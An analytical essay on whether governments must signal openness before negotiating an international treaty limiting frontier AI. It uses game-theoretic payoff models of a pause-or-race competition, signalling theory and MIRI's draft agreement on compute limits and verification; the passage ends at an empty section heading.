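# Signalling openness to an international AI treaty, and the problem of pausing alone

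## What signalling openness means, and why talks might depend on it

An international treaty on advanced AI would commit governments to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. It would also need verification, a way for parties to check that the others are complying. No government has signed such a treaty. The most ambitious proposals would forbid superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American officials who use the phrase may mean any AI, including ordinary chatbots.) Negotiations on limits might depend on heads of government first signalling that they would accept a treaty if others did.

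Suppose a president has heard the warnings about advanced AI and more or less believes them. She would sign a treaty that also bound her rivals, but she would not stop alone, because a state that slows by itself "risks falling behind rivals" (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause, accepts that countries will not give up a competitive advantage for long while others keep theirs.

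Her counterpart abroad may be in the same position, and whether that helps depends on what each of them wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint, so friendly declarations change nothing. In a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if it does not. Doubt is then the main obstacle, and reducing it could matter a great deal, though how much doubt a country can tolerate depends on the payoffs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*) that any leader who understood the danger would want a treaty, because even the winner of the race would die. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance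 of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. So which game the two leaders are in depends partly on what they believe about AI, and neither can see the other's beliefs directly.

### Four acts that people confuse

A government signals openness when, without yet restraining itself, it shows by a statement or act that it would accept a treaty if others did. Donald Trump came close to this on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say that the United States would accept any particular limit, and according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

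Proposing talks is different from signalling openness to a treaty, because a government can call a meeting without revealing what it would accept there. In September 2026 the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland, with the support of more than 20 leaders, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China did not sign and that Washington opposed global governance of AI altogether. Norway and Finland have little frontier AI to give up, so their proposal was easier to make and is less informative about the countries that matter most.

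Unilateral restraint means stopping or limiting an activity without any agreement that others will do the same. It can be partial. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back a bill that would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, according to a hostile opinion piece, Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Under such a ban, existing data centres could keep running, and companies could keep training new models in them.

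A halt goes further and stops the development of more capable frontier AI. A pause is a halt for a set time. Neither requires switching off the AI that people already use.

A government can also make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop that takes effect only if named others stop too. This resembles a signal of openness, but it specifies who has to do what, so outsiders can later judge whether the government kept its word.

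These distinctions matter because the best-known objection to restraint, that halting alone might give China the lead, applies to only some of these acts. It is a serious argument against halting alone. By itself, it is no reason for the president not to say "we would sign if China did", because saying so does not involve closing any data centres.

### Why willingness might have to come first

The most mundane reason is that a treaty text takes lawyers, engineers and intelligence officers months of work, and they need authority from the top to do it. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, reported on 21 September that even a hotline deal, which would impose no limits, was waiting for Trump's own decision. In the same week his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue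 on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times reported. An official who works under that policy can perhaps sketch a verification scheme privately, but can hardly test it with Chinese officials.

A refusal can also hurt a leader at home. If she proposes limits and the other side says no, she has shown domestic opponents that she was willing to restrict her own country, and she has gained nothing for it. The proposal is less risky if the other side has already hinted that it would listen. This argument is plausible, but it extends the standard theory of why leaders lose support at home. That theory concerns leaders who break their word, whereas this leader has kept hers and looks naive because the other side refused.

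Proposals from a rival also look like traps. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged Washington in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown with Beijing, the calls were seen in China as an American attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15, so a freeze at those levels would preserve a five-to-one American lead. American hawks, in turn, worry that China would want a freeze so that it could catch up in secret. A proposal might get a fairer reading if each government had already shown that it would accept limits on itself.

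The last reason is time, and it seems the strongest. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, install tamper-resistant monitoring, and let rivals confirm all of it. Governments cannot set this up in the weeks after a summit, and delay makes the job harder. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today. In two years, a run of the same length would take about 1,100 chips at the low estimate and about three at the high one. Inspectors can find a hall containing a thousand chips, but they will not find three chips. Barnett classes a state's refusal of verification as reversible, since governments can change their minds, and algorithmic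 progress as almost impossible to reverse. A leader can still announce her willingness later, but by then inspectors may be able to verify much less.

Engineers could build many of the tools for pacing AI development even if their government had promised nothing. Free Beacon reports that thousands of AI company employees have signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort on these tools. But engineers would need political permission to test them in a rival's data centres, especially the military ones, where Barnett expects states to resist.

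### The case against speaking early

A buyer who tells the seller that she must have the house will pay more for it. Trump applied the same reasoning to AI after his September meeting with Xi, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On this view, the American lead is a bargaining asset, and a president who says early that she would accept limits has made a concession before China has offered anything. China could give nothing in return and ask for advanced chips as well.

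Another worry is that a rival could exploit the agreement by talking warmly, or even signing, and then continuing in secret, while states that have not joined continue openly. Free Beacon points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying there were five recognised nuclear powers when it was ratified and that four more countries have become nuclear powers since. The article credits American power with most of the restraint, because allies under American protection saw no need for a bomb. The count alone proves little, since nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. The point about allies is stronger, and it suggests that states keep to limits when something besides the treaty's text makes restraint safe for them.

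The bargaining objection does apply to signals of openness, although a government that adds the condition "if others did" concedes less than one that makes an unconditional offer. Exploitation is mainly a danger for a government that has begun to restrain itself. A government that has only signalled openness has not slowed down, so a rival has nothing to exploit unless that government's own legislators and companies ease off because of the talks.

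Some people also feel that reassuring an adversary does it a favour it has not earned. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) answers this objection in a related case, where the United States wants to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise limits how AI is used and involves no halt. The paper argues that reassurance serves the side that gives it, because a rival with less to fear has less reason to start a preventive war. It notes that at some points in the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. The argument carries over to a treaty only for leaders who already think the race is dangerous to their own country, and it will not persuade those who expect to win safely.

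### Cheap and costly signals

A government that says it would sign a treaty may be insincere, so others need a reason to believe it. A cheap signal is one that an insincere sender loses nothing by sending. *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, a study of herbal clinics in Ghana and Tanzania, gives the example of a smile, which honest and dishonest people can display equally easily. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that an insincere sender would not want to make.

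The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. A leader can tie her hands by creating "audience costs", which domestic audiences impose if she fails to follow through on a threat or commitment. Or she can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. A man ties his hands if he gives a friend £500 to donate to a party he detests should he ever smoke again. He loses nothing while he keeps his promise. A tenant sinks a cost if she pays for a new kitchen to show the landlord that she means to stay, because the money is gone whatever she does next. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats this as the difference between commitment and signalling. The smoker's arrangement commits him by changing what he will want to do later, whereas the landlord learns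 something about the tenant from the kitchen.

For AI, a public pledge would be an attempt to tie hands, and installing monitoring equipment in one's own data centres before any treaty required it would sink a cost. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs could hold back a state on the verge of overwhelming power. The penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed the gain, which might be enormous. Voters may not punish a president who deceives an adversary to their benefit, and the people who made the promise may have left office before it is tested. A signal of openness has less to achieve, since it only has to start a negotiation.

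Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studies how one party can convince a mistrustful other that it will cooperate rather than exploit the other's cooperation. He finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Suppose a merchant ships a first crate to a new customer before any payment. An honest merchant expects 100 from years of trade, while a swindler plans to win the customer's confidence, take a prepayment worth 20 and vanish. Both would ship a crate worth 10, so the customer learns nothing from it. Only the honest merchant would ship one worth 30, and neither would ship one worth 150. With AI, the prize for an untrustworthy state may be world dominance, so a concession large enough that such a state wouldn't match it could be more than an honest state dares to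 make.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts. But two survey experiments in *Price of Peace* (2020), which asked Americans about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds. As a result, the signals drove opinion further apart. The respondents were members of the public rather than intelligence analysts, though a president who wants a treaty has to persuade the public too.

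Words alone may also carry more weight than the term "cheap talk" suggests. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a formal model in which states can credibly reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative. This could work partly because a hostile government has to hide whatever contradicts its narrative, which is burdensome. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* similarly finds that a leader can reveal her true preferences just by stating them if businesses make costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. For example, investors who believed a president's statement that she supported AI limits might cut back on data centres, which a president who secretly meant to race would not want.

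### "Precondition" as a claim to test

The strong form of the claim is that negotiations over limits cannot begin until leaders have shown willingness, while a weaker form says only that showing it makes negotiations more likely. Other writers point to different conditions. The Korea Times article argues that a slowdown must come first, to allow time to build verification. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman traces arms control between adversaries to the uncertainty that domestic political change creates, such as when a new leader takes over. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman thinks a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

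Some of these fit together, since a crisis might be what makes a leader speak. This makes the idea harder to test. If leaders signal openness only when agreement is already close, signals will precede every treaty without causing any. Cases where a leader signalled and nothing followed are therefore as informative as the successes, and a binding limit reached without a prior signal would count heavily against the strong form.

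Whether the claim holds also depends on the kind of talks. In talks about risks, governments exchange warnings, report incidents or agree on norms, and each goes on developing AI as before. In negotiations over limits, they discuss how much capability, computing power or speed each will give up. Trump accepted a hotline in the same days that he refused deeper cooperation, so talks about risks evidently do not require openness to limits. They also do not reliably lead to limits. UN experts first met on cyber conflict in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015, and the permanent body now continuing their work is still non-binding, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts.

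Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described three steps between the two kinds of talks, which The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* summarises. The first is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second is agreed testing before release, and the third and hardest is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Governments could take the first two steps and leave the competition between them largely unchanged. When Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

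## How sure of a rival a country must be before it stops

A president who would sign a treaty but would not stop alone has to judge how likely her rival is to stop too. She can't be certain, and how confident she needs to be depends on what she expects to gain by winning the race, what she expects to lose by coming second, and how dangerous she thinks the race is. Some short algebra shows how these trade off.

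### The payoff table

Suppose two countries each choose to pause or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. One country then faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own country pauses | R (both pause) | S (pause alone) |
| Own country races | T (race alone) | P (both race) |

The letters stand for reward (R), sucker's payoff (S), temptation (T) and punishment (P). In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, both pausing is better than both racing (R > P), and pausing alone is worse than joining the race (S < P). The only difference is that racing while the rival pauses is better than both pausing in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) but worse in a trust dilemma (T < R).

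Let p be the president's confidence that her rival will pause. On average, pausing brings her pR + (1 − p)S and racing brings her pT + (1 − p)P. Pausing is therefore better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), and the two choices are equally good at

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In a trust dilemma, a country should pause if its confidence that its rival will pause is above p*, and otherwise race. R − T is what the country gains by pausing instead of racing when its rival pauses. P − S is what it loses by pausing instead of racing when its rival races.

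### A worked example

Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let a mutual pause be worth 10, winning the race 12, losing it 0 and a catastrophe −20. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is q if one or both countries race, and zero if both pause.

Racing alone is then worth T = 12(1 − q) − 20q, or 12 − 32q. Pausing alone is worth S = −20q, because the rival's race can still end in catastrophe. If both race, each can expect P = 6(1 − q) − 20q, or 6 − 26q. Putting these into the formula gives p* = (6 − 6q) / (4 + 26q).

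| Chance of catastrophe (q) | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10.4 | 4.7 | −1 | no confidence is enough |
| 10% | 10 | 8.8 | 3.4 | −2 | 82% |
| 20% | 10 | 5.6 | 0.8 | −4 | 52% |
| 50% | 10 | −4 | −7 | −10 | 18% |

Belief in the danger and trust in the rival can thus partly replace each other. To stop, a president who puts the danger at 10 percent needs to be about 82 percent sure that her rival will stop too. If her own scientists persuade her that the danger is 20 percent, she needs to be only about 52 percent sure, even though she has learned nothing new about the other government. But below q = 6.25 percent, T is above R, and no amount of trust is enough for her to stop.

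Compared with a mutual pause, winning adds 2 and catastrophe subtracts 30, which is 15 times as much, so the cut-off is 1/(1 + 15), or 6.25 percent. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same rule for a simpler set of payoffs. If a leader thinks catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma at a 10 percent risk. The threshold falls to 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if the two are equal. One commenter objected that winning could be worth more to an ageing leader, who might live more or less forever with superintelligence and die without it. The post's author doubted that many government leaders think this way yet.

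### What a costly step tells the rival

The same numbers show how a sincere state can distinguish itself from an insincere one. Suppose the sincere state puts q at 20 percent. If both sides move from racing to pausing, its payoff rises from 0.8 to 10, a gain of 9.2. An insincere state sees no danger and would like the rival to pause while it races on, which would raise its payoff from 6 to 12, a gain of 6.

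Sincere and insincere states would both announce that they will stop if the rival does, so the announcement alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose they must also take a step that lowers a state's payoff by 7, such as mothballing some data centres. If the rival responds by pausing, the sincere state still gains 2.2 overall but the insincere one loses 1, so only the sincere state takes the step. Any reduction between 6 and 9.2 would separate them, which is a simple example of Kydd's condition.

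A sincere state must take the step before it knows whether the rival will respond. If the rival races anyway, the state loses the 7. The step is therefore worth taking only if the chance of a response is above 7/9.2, or about 76 percent. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe an optimistic school which holds that benign states can always find signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". Such signals exist in this example, but a sincere state that thinks its rival is probably hostile will not send one.

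Sincerity is harder to signal if the insincere state has more to gain. Suppose it values winning at 20 instead of 12. Racing while the rival pauses then brings it 10 more than a mutual race does, which exceeds the sincere state's 9.2. A step that lowers both states' payoffs equally can no longer distinguish them, so the step has to hurt the insincere state more. Inspections may do this, because a country that means to stop has little to hide and might lose only 3 from the nuisance of inspectors, while one that means to keep racing would have to build a second, secret site and might lose 12.

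The size of the rival's response also matters. The model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* implies that a state which rewards cooperation generously gives hostile states a reason to fake it. If the rival in the example offered only half a pause, worth half as much to each side, the insincere state would gain 3 from it and the sincere one 4.6. A step that required giving up 4 would then be enough to tell them apart, because only the sincere state would gain more than it gave up. Small exchanges therefore let a country learn about its rival with less sacrifice, but much of the race continues in the meantime.

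### Why some models find no way out

Whether a formal model of the AI race ends in a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how it accounts for catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition, and in equilibrium every state cuts safety to the minimum. The paper leaves catastrophe out of the formula because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a later one. This resembles setting q to zero in the worked example, where T is above R. The model may well describe how some leaders think, but it can't show that a leader who takes catastrophe seriously faces the same game.

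In a founding 2016 model of AI races, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied how capability, enmity and information affect how much safety competing teams give up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that this leaves aside why the players invest at all. Their own model, written at the think tank RAND, is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When it is less than c, the game is a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

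With these payoffs, the confidence a country needs in the coordination game, p*, is (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country wins 30 percent of the time against an accelerating one, the expected advantage from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. A country must then be 80 percent sure that its rival will stop too if the shared cost is 20, but only 10 percent sure if it is 160.

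Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Here AGI ends the game, so the punishment may never come. Suppose the countries commit to fixed strategies, and accelerating alone is worth 4 more than its cost in the round when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, cooperation survives if careful development earns about 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone before AGI arrives. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 4 more per round. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, at least in this version of the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies more games of this kind and also finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions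 for cooperation.

In the most pessimistic of these models, the risk of catastrophe deters nobody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares the country that deploys AGI first with the one that follows. If the AGI turns out to be uncontrollable, both suffer the same ruin. The ruin therefore cancels out of the comparison, and each country still prefers to go first, however terrible that ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a country deploys although it expects to lose by doing so, and shows that this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence is different, because a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive.

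The same cancellation occurs in the worked example, where P − S comes to 6 − 6q and the −20 drops out. But the −20 remains in R − T, which applies when the rival pauses, and Tan's indifference condition has no counterpart to that comparison. Tan defends the omission by saying that the model concerns a race already under way, where the opponent's acceleration is the default. In effect, this sets p to zero. If a rival might still stop, the danger counts again, so Tan and the RAND paper differ mostly on whether it is too late for a rival to stop.

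### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence as it once raced for the atomic bomb. They adopt two of their opponents' assumptions without defending them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that, it would have to bring a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to match, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence so that they could not threaten retaliation. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

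They argue that, on those assumptions, the race itself threatens a state's survival. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival might stay calm if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. Secrecy might help, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but in that case the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety. Successful espionage would let the rival keep pace, and failed espionage would give it more reason to use force.

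The other two dangers arise even if there is no war. A leap sudden enough to overwhelm every other military leaves little time to work out how to control the system that made it. The few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That makes a coup much easier, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

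Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation best whatever the rival did and contradicts their text.) With these numbers p* is 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival would cooperate. This fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation.

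In another, much less comforting example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with survival would go ahead, and on these numbers they are right, because building is safe 90 percent of the time and holding back only 80 percent. The United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build it before it stopped. They could reply that this example counts only loss of control. If war and the collapse of democracy at home raised the total danger of building to 40 percent, the United States would need to be more than 60 percent sure, which is still far above 11 percent.

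They also argue that p* falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. This is true if the payoff for cooperating alone stays fixed. But a rival's decisive advantage would make cooperating alone terrible too, which pushes p* back up. So their case that the race is a trust dilemma seems stronger than their case that a little trust is enough.

Their argument about verification somewhat supports the second point. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most military technology, because the project would need enormous data centres that rivals could observe from outside, and because no economy yet depends on it. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. The rate of algorithmic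 progress that Barnett cites makes this a large concession. They think political will is the bigger obstacle, but they also doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state whose survival was at stake.

### Are we doomed to an AI race?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a country prefers to pause. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophic loss of control. W runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner has been racing, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner has been pausing.

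In the model, the state with greater capability is more likely to win, and σ measures how much luck affects the outcome. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra lead of 0.15 on the model's scale. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, they have even odds when both race or both pause, but if only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time.

From these assumptions Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let s be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state keeps to a pause that its rival also keeps if

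C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the decision to race or pause depends on C, which is how bad a leader thinks catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If C is below about 1.6, she races whatever she expects her rival to do, which the paper calls "Preemption". Above about 8.9, she pauses regardless ("Safe Harmony"). In between is "Trust", where each state pauses if it expects the other to, and p* is how sure it must be that the other will. With the model's own payoffs, p* is about 79 percent when C is 2, 48 percent when C is 3 and 20 percent when C is 5.

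Smaller stakes make a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing makes victory less certain than before. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But somebody always wins in the equations, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is.

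A big lead causes a different problem, called "Subversion". In a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3, twice what racing adds, can safely pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard will almost certainly lose if both pause, so it keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9. If the United States were that far ahead, persuading China to pause would be the harder task, and American reassurance alone would not be enough.

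The model's "moratorium" is also milder than a treaty that forbids superintelligence. Nobody would win the race under such a treaty, but in the model one state still wins, safely, when both pause. That is closer to a slower, perfectly careful race. A leader who badly wants the technology might accept such a race but refuse a ban.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that leaders increasingly see loss of control as costly, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up. This is weak evidence for any particular threshold, because a poll in which 61 percent of Americans call AI a threat to humanity does not show whether a president thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, or nine times as bad. Biden's successor also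 revoked the order in January 2025. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither fact affects whether the equations are correct, but both are reasons for some caution about the paper's view of the political trend.

### When leaders disagree about the danger

This is less reassuring if the two leaders see the danger differently. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact both sides share. Like Abraham and colleagues, they leave differing beliefs to future work. In the worked example, a rival who puts q at 5 percent races whatever anyone else does. If an American president thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China's leaders hold this view, she can be at most 50 percent sure that they will stop. That is too little for her to stop, even if she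 puts q at 20 percent.

One side's doubts can also add to the other's. Suppose the president puts q at 20 percent and so needs 52 percent confidence, while China's leaders privately put it at 10 percent and need 82 percent. Each would keep pausing if the other did. But China's leaders think there is a 25 percent chance that the president is a committed racer, which leaves them at most 75 percent sure of her, so they race. If she works this out, she races too. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this kind of spiral. In the model, each state almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but even an arbitrarily small chance that the other wants to arm regardless can make an arms race certain.

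*Arms Races and Negotiations* shows that if committed racers are rare enough, non-binding talk before the decision can bring the likelihood of a race close to zero in one equilibrium of the game. This qualifies the earlier claim that announcements are useless, which came from an example with two types of state that both wanted to say the same thing. Baliga and Sjöström instead allow many degrees of willingness to arm. Their result still requires that most governments prefer mutual restraint, and the two capitals doubt that this is true of AI.

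Leaders may also disagree about whose victory would be more dangerous. Tan notes that AI developers tend to trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. If each country thinks its own victory carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the other's 30 percent, the average is still 20 percent, but racing alone looks better (8.8 instead of 5.6) and pausing alone looks worse (−6 instead of −4). Each country must then be 86 percent sure that the other will pause, up from 52 percent, before it pauses too. Warnings about AI can therefore make a pause less likely if each government takes them to be about the other's AI.

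### Governments that don't control everyone

Treating a country as one player hides much of what a rival has to worry about. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also plays a game against the other party, with an election every four years. Confidence that China or America will pause therefore depends on several things. Suppose a leader is 90 percent sure that her counterpart is sincere, 80 percent sure that his companies would obey him, and 80 percent sure that his policy would outlast him. If these are independent, she is only about 58 percent sure of an actual pause. That would be enough for her to pause if she put the danger at 20 percent, but not if she put it at 10 percent.

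Companies can also start the race on their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, ran role-playing games about advanced AI and saw races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. Purely commercial races tended to appear when governments gave companies wide freedom and ignored the risks. A signal from a head of government means little if companies can carry on regardless.

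*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, describes how a third party can provoke conflict with a public message. In a trust dilemma, where each of two players becomes more hawkish if the other does, a message from a hawkish extremist can provoke both into hawkish acts. A senator or company executive who declares that the other side is certain to cheat might have the same effect on the governments in AI talks, even if neither president believed the claim at first.

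### If a small lead decides everything

Hawks' main objection is that second place might be as bad as catastrophe. If the payoff for losing in the worked example changes from 0 to −20, the 6.25 percent cut-off stays the same, because losing affects neither R nor T. The fear of losing therefore cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, a point the LessWrong post also makes. But the trust required, p*, rises from 52 to 74 percent at a 20 percent risk, and from 82 to 92 percent at a 10 percent risk, so a country in a trust dilemma can still need more trust than it is ever likely to have.

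The same thing happens in the model of Roussel and colleagues if σ shrinks towards zero, so that even a tiny lead decides the winner. Two equal states in this winner-takes-all race will still keep to a mutual pause if C is above about 2.3, but neither will pause alone at any C. When C is 3, each state must be 81 percent confident in its rival before it pauses, up from 48 percent. Some researchers, including Leonard Dung, a co-author of the paper, have questioned whether winning would be so decisive. If it would not be, states need much less confidence in each other.

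Verification raises p directly, but Tan warns that it could become dangerous near the end of the race. The leader can be careful as long as inspectors confirm that its rival is years away, but if they report that one side is about to succeed, the other may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance to share the prize. In the original example, where losing is worth 0, suppose the winner keeps 8 of its 12 and gives the loser 4. T then cannot exceed 8, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears even if nobody sees any danger, and at a 20 percent risk p* falls from 52 to about 17 percent. Most plausible gains in trust would have a smaller effect. But the arrangement depends on the winner keeping the agreement, and if superintelligence really brought complete dominance, the loser could not enforce it.

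## What treaty advocates ask leaders to do first

Tan's bargain lets one country win the race and compensate the loser, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants an agreement under which no country wins. Its technical governance team published a complete draft in November 2025, two months after MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The team, Yudkowsky and Soares all ask a lot of heads of government, but none of them asks any country to stop first.

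### What leaders would be agreeing to

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other states would join later, and Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries are powerful enough that they could attract nearly all of them. Members would halt work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

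The main limit applies to training, the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, notes that GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP, and that about 30 models had done so by 2025. Companies could keep running the AI they already have, but they could not train another model on that scale.

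To enforce the limit, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, but 16 would take about two years, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to find them.

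The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same job. This progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could interview them and protect any who report violations.

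The advocates also acknowledge that the agreement would require giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is much more dangerous.

### The message to other capitals

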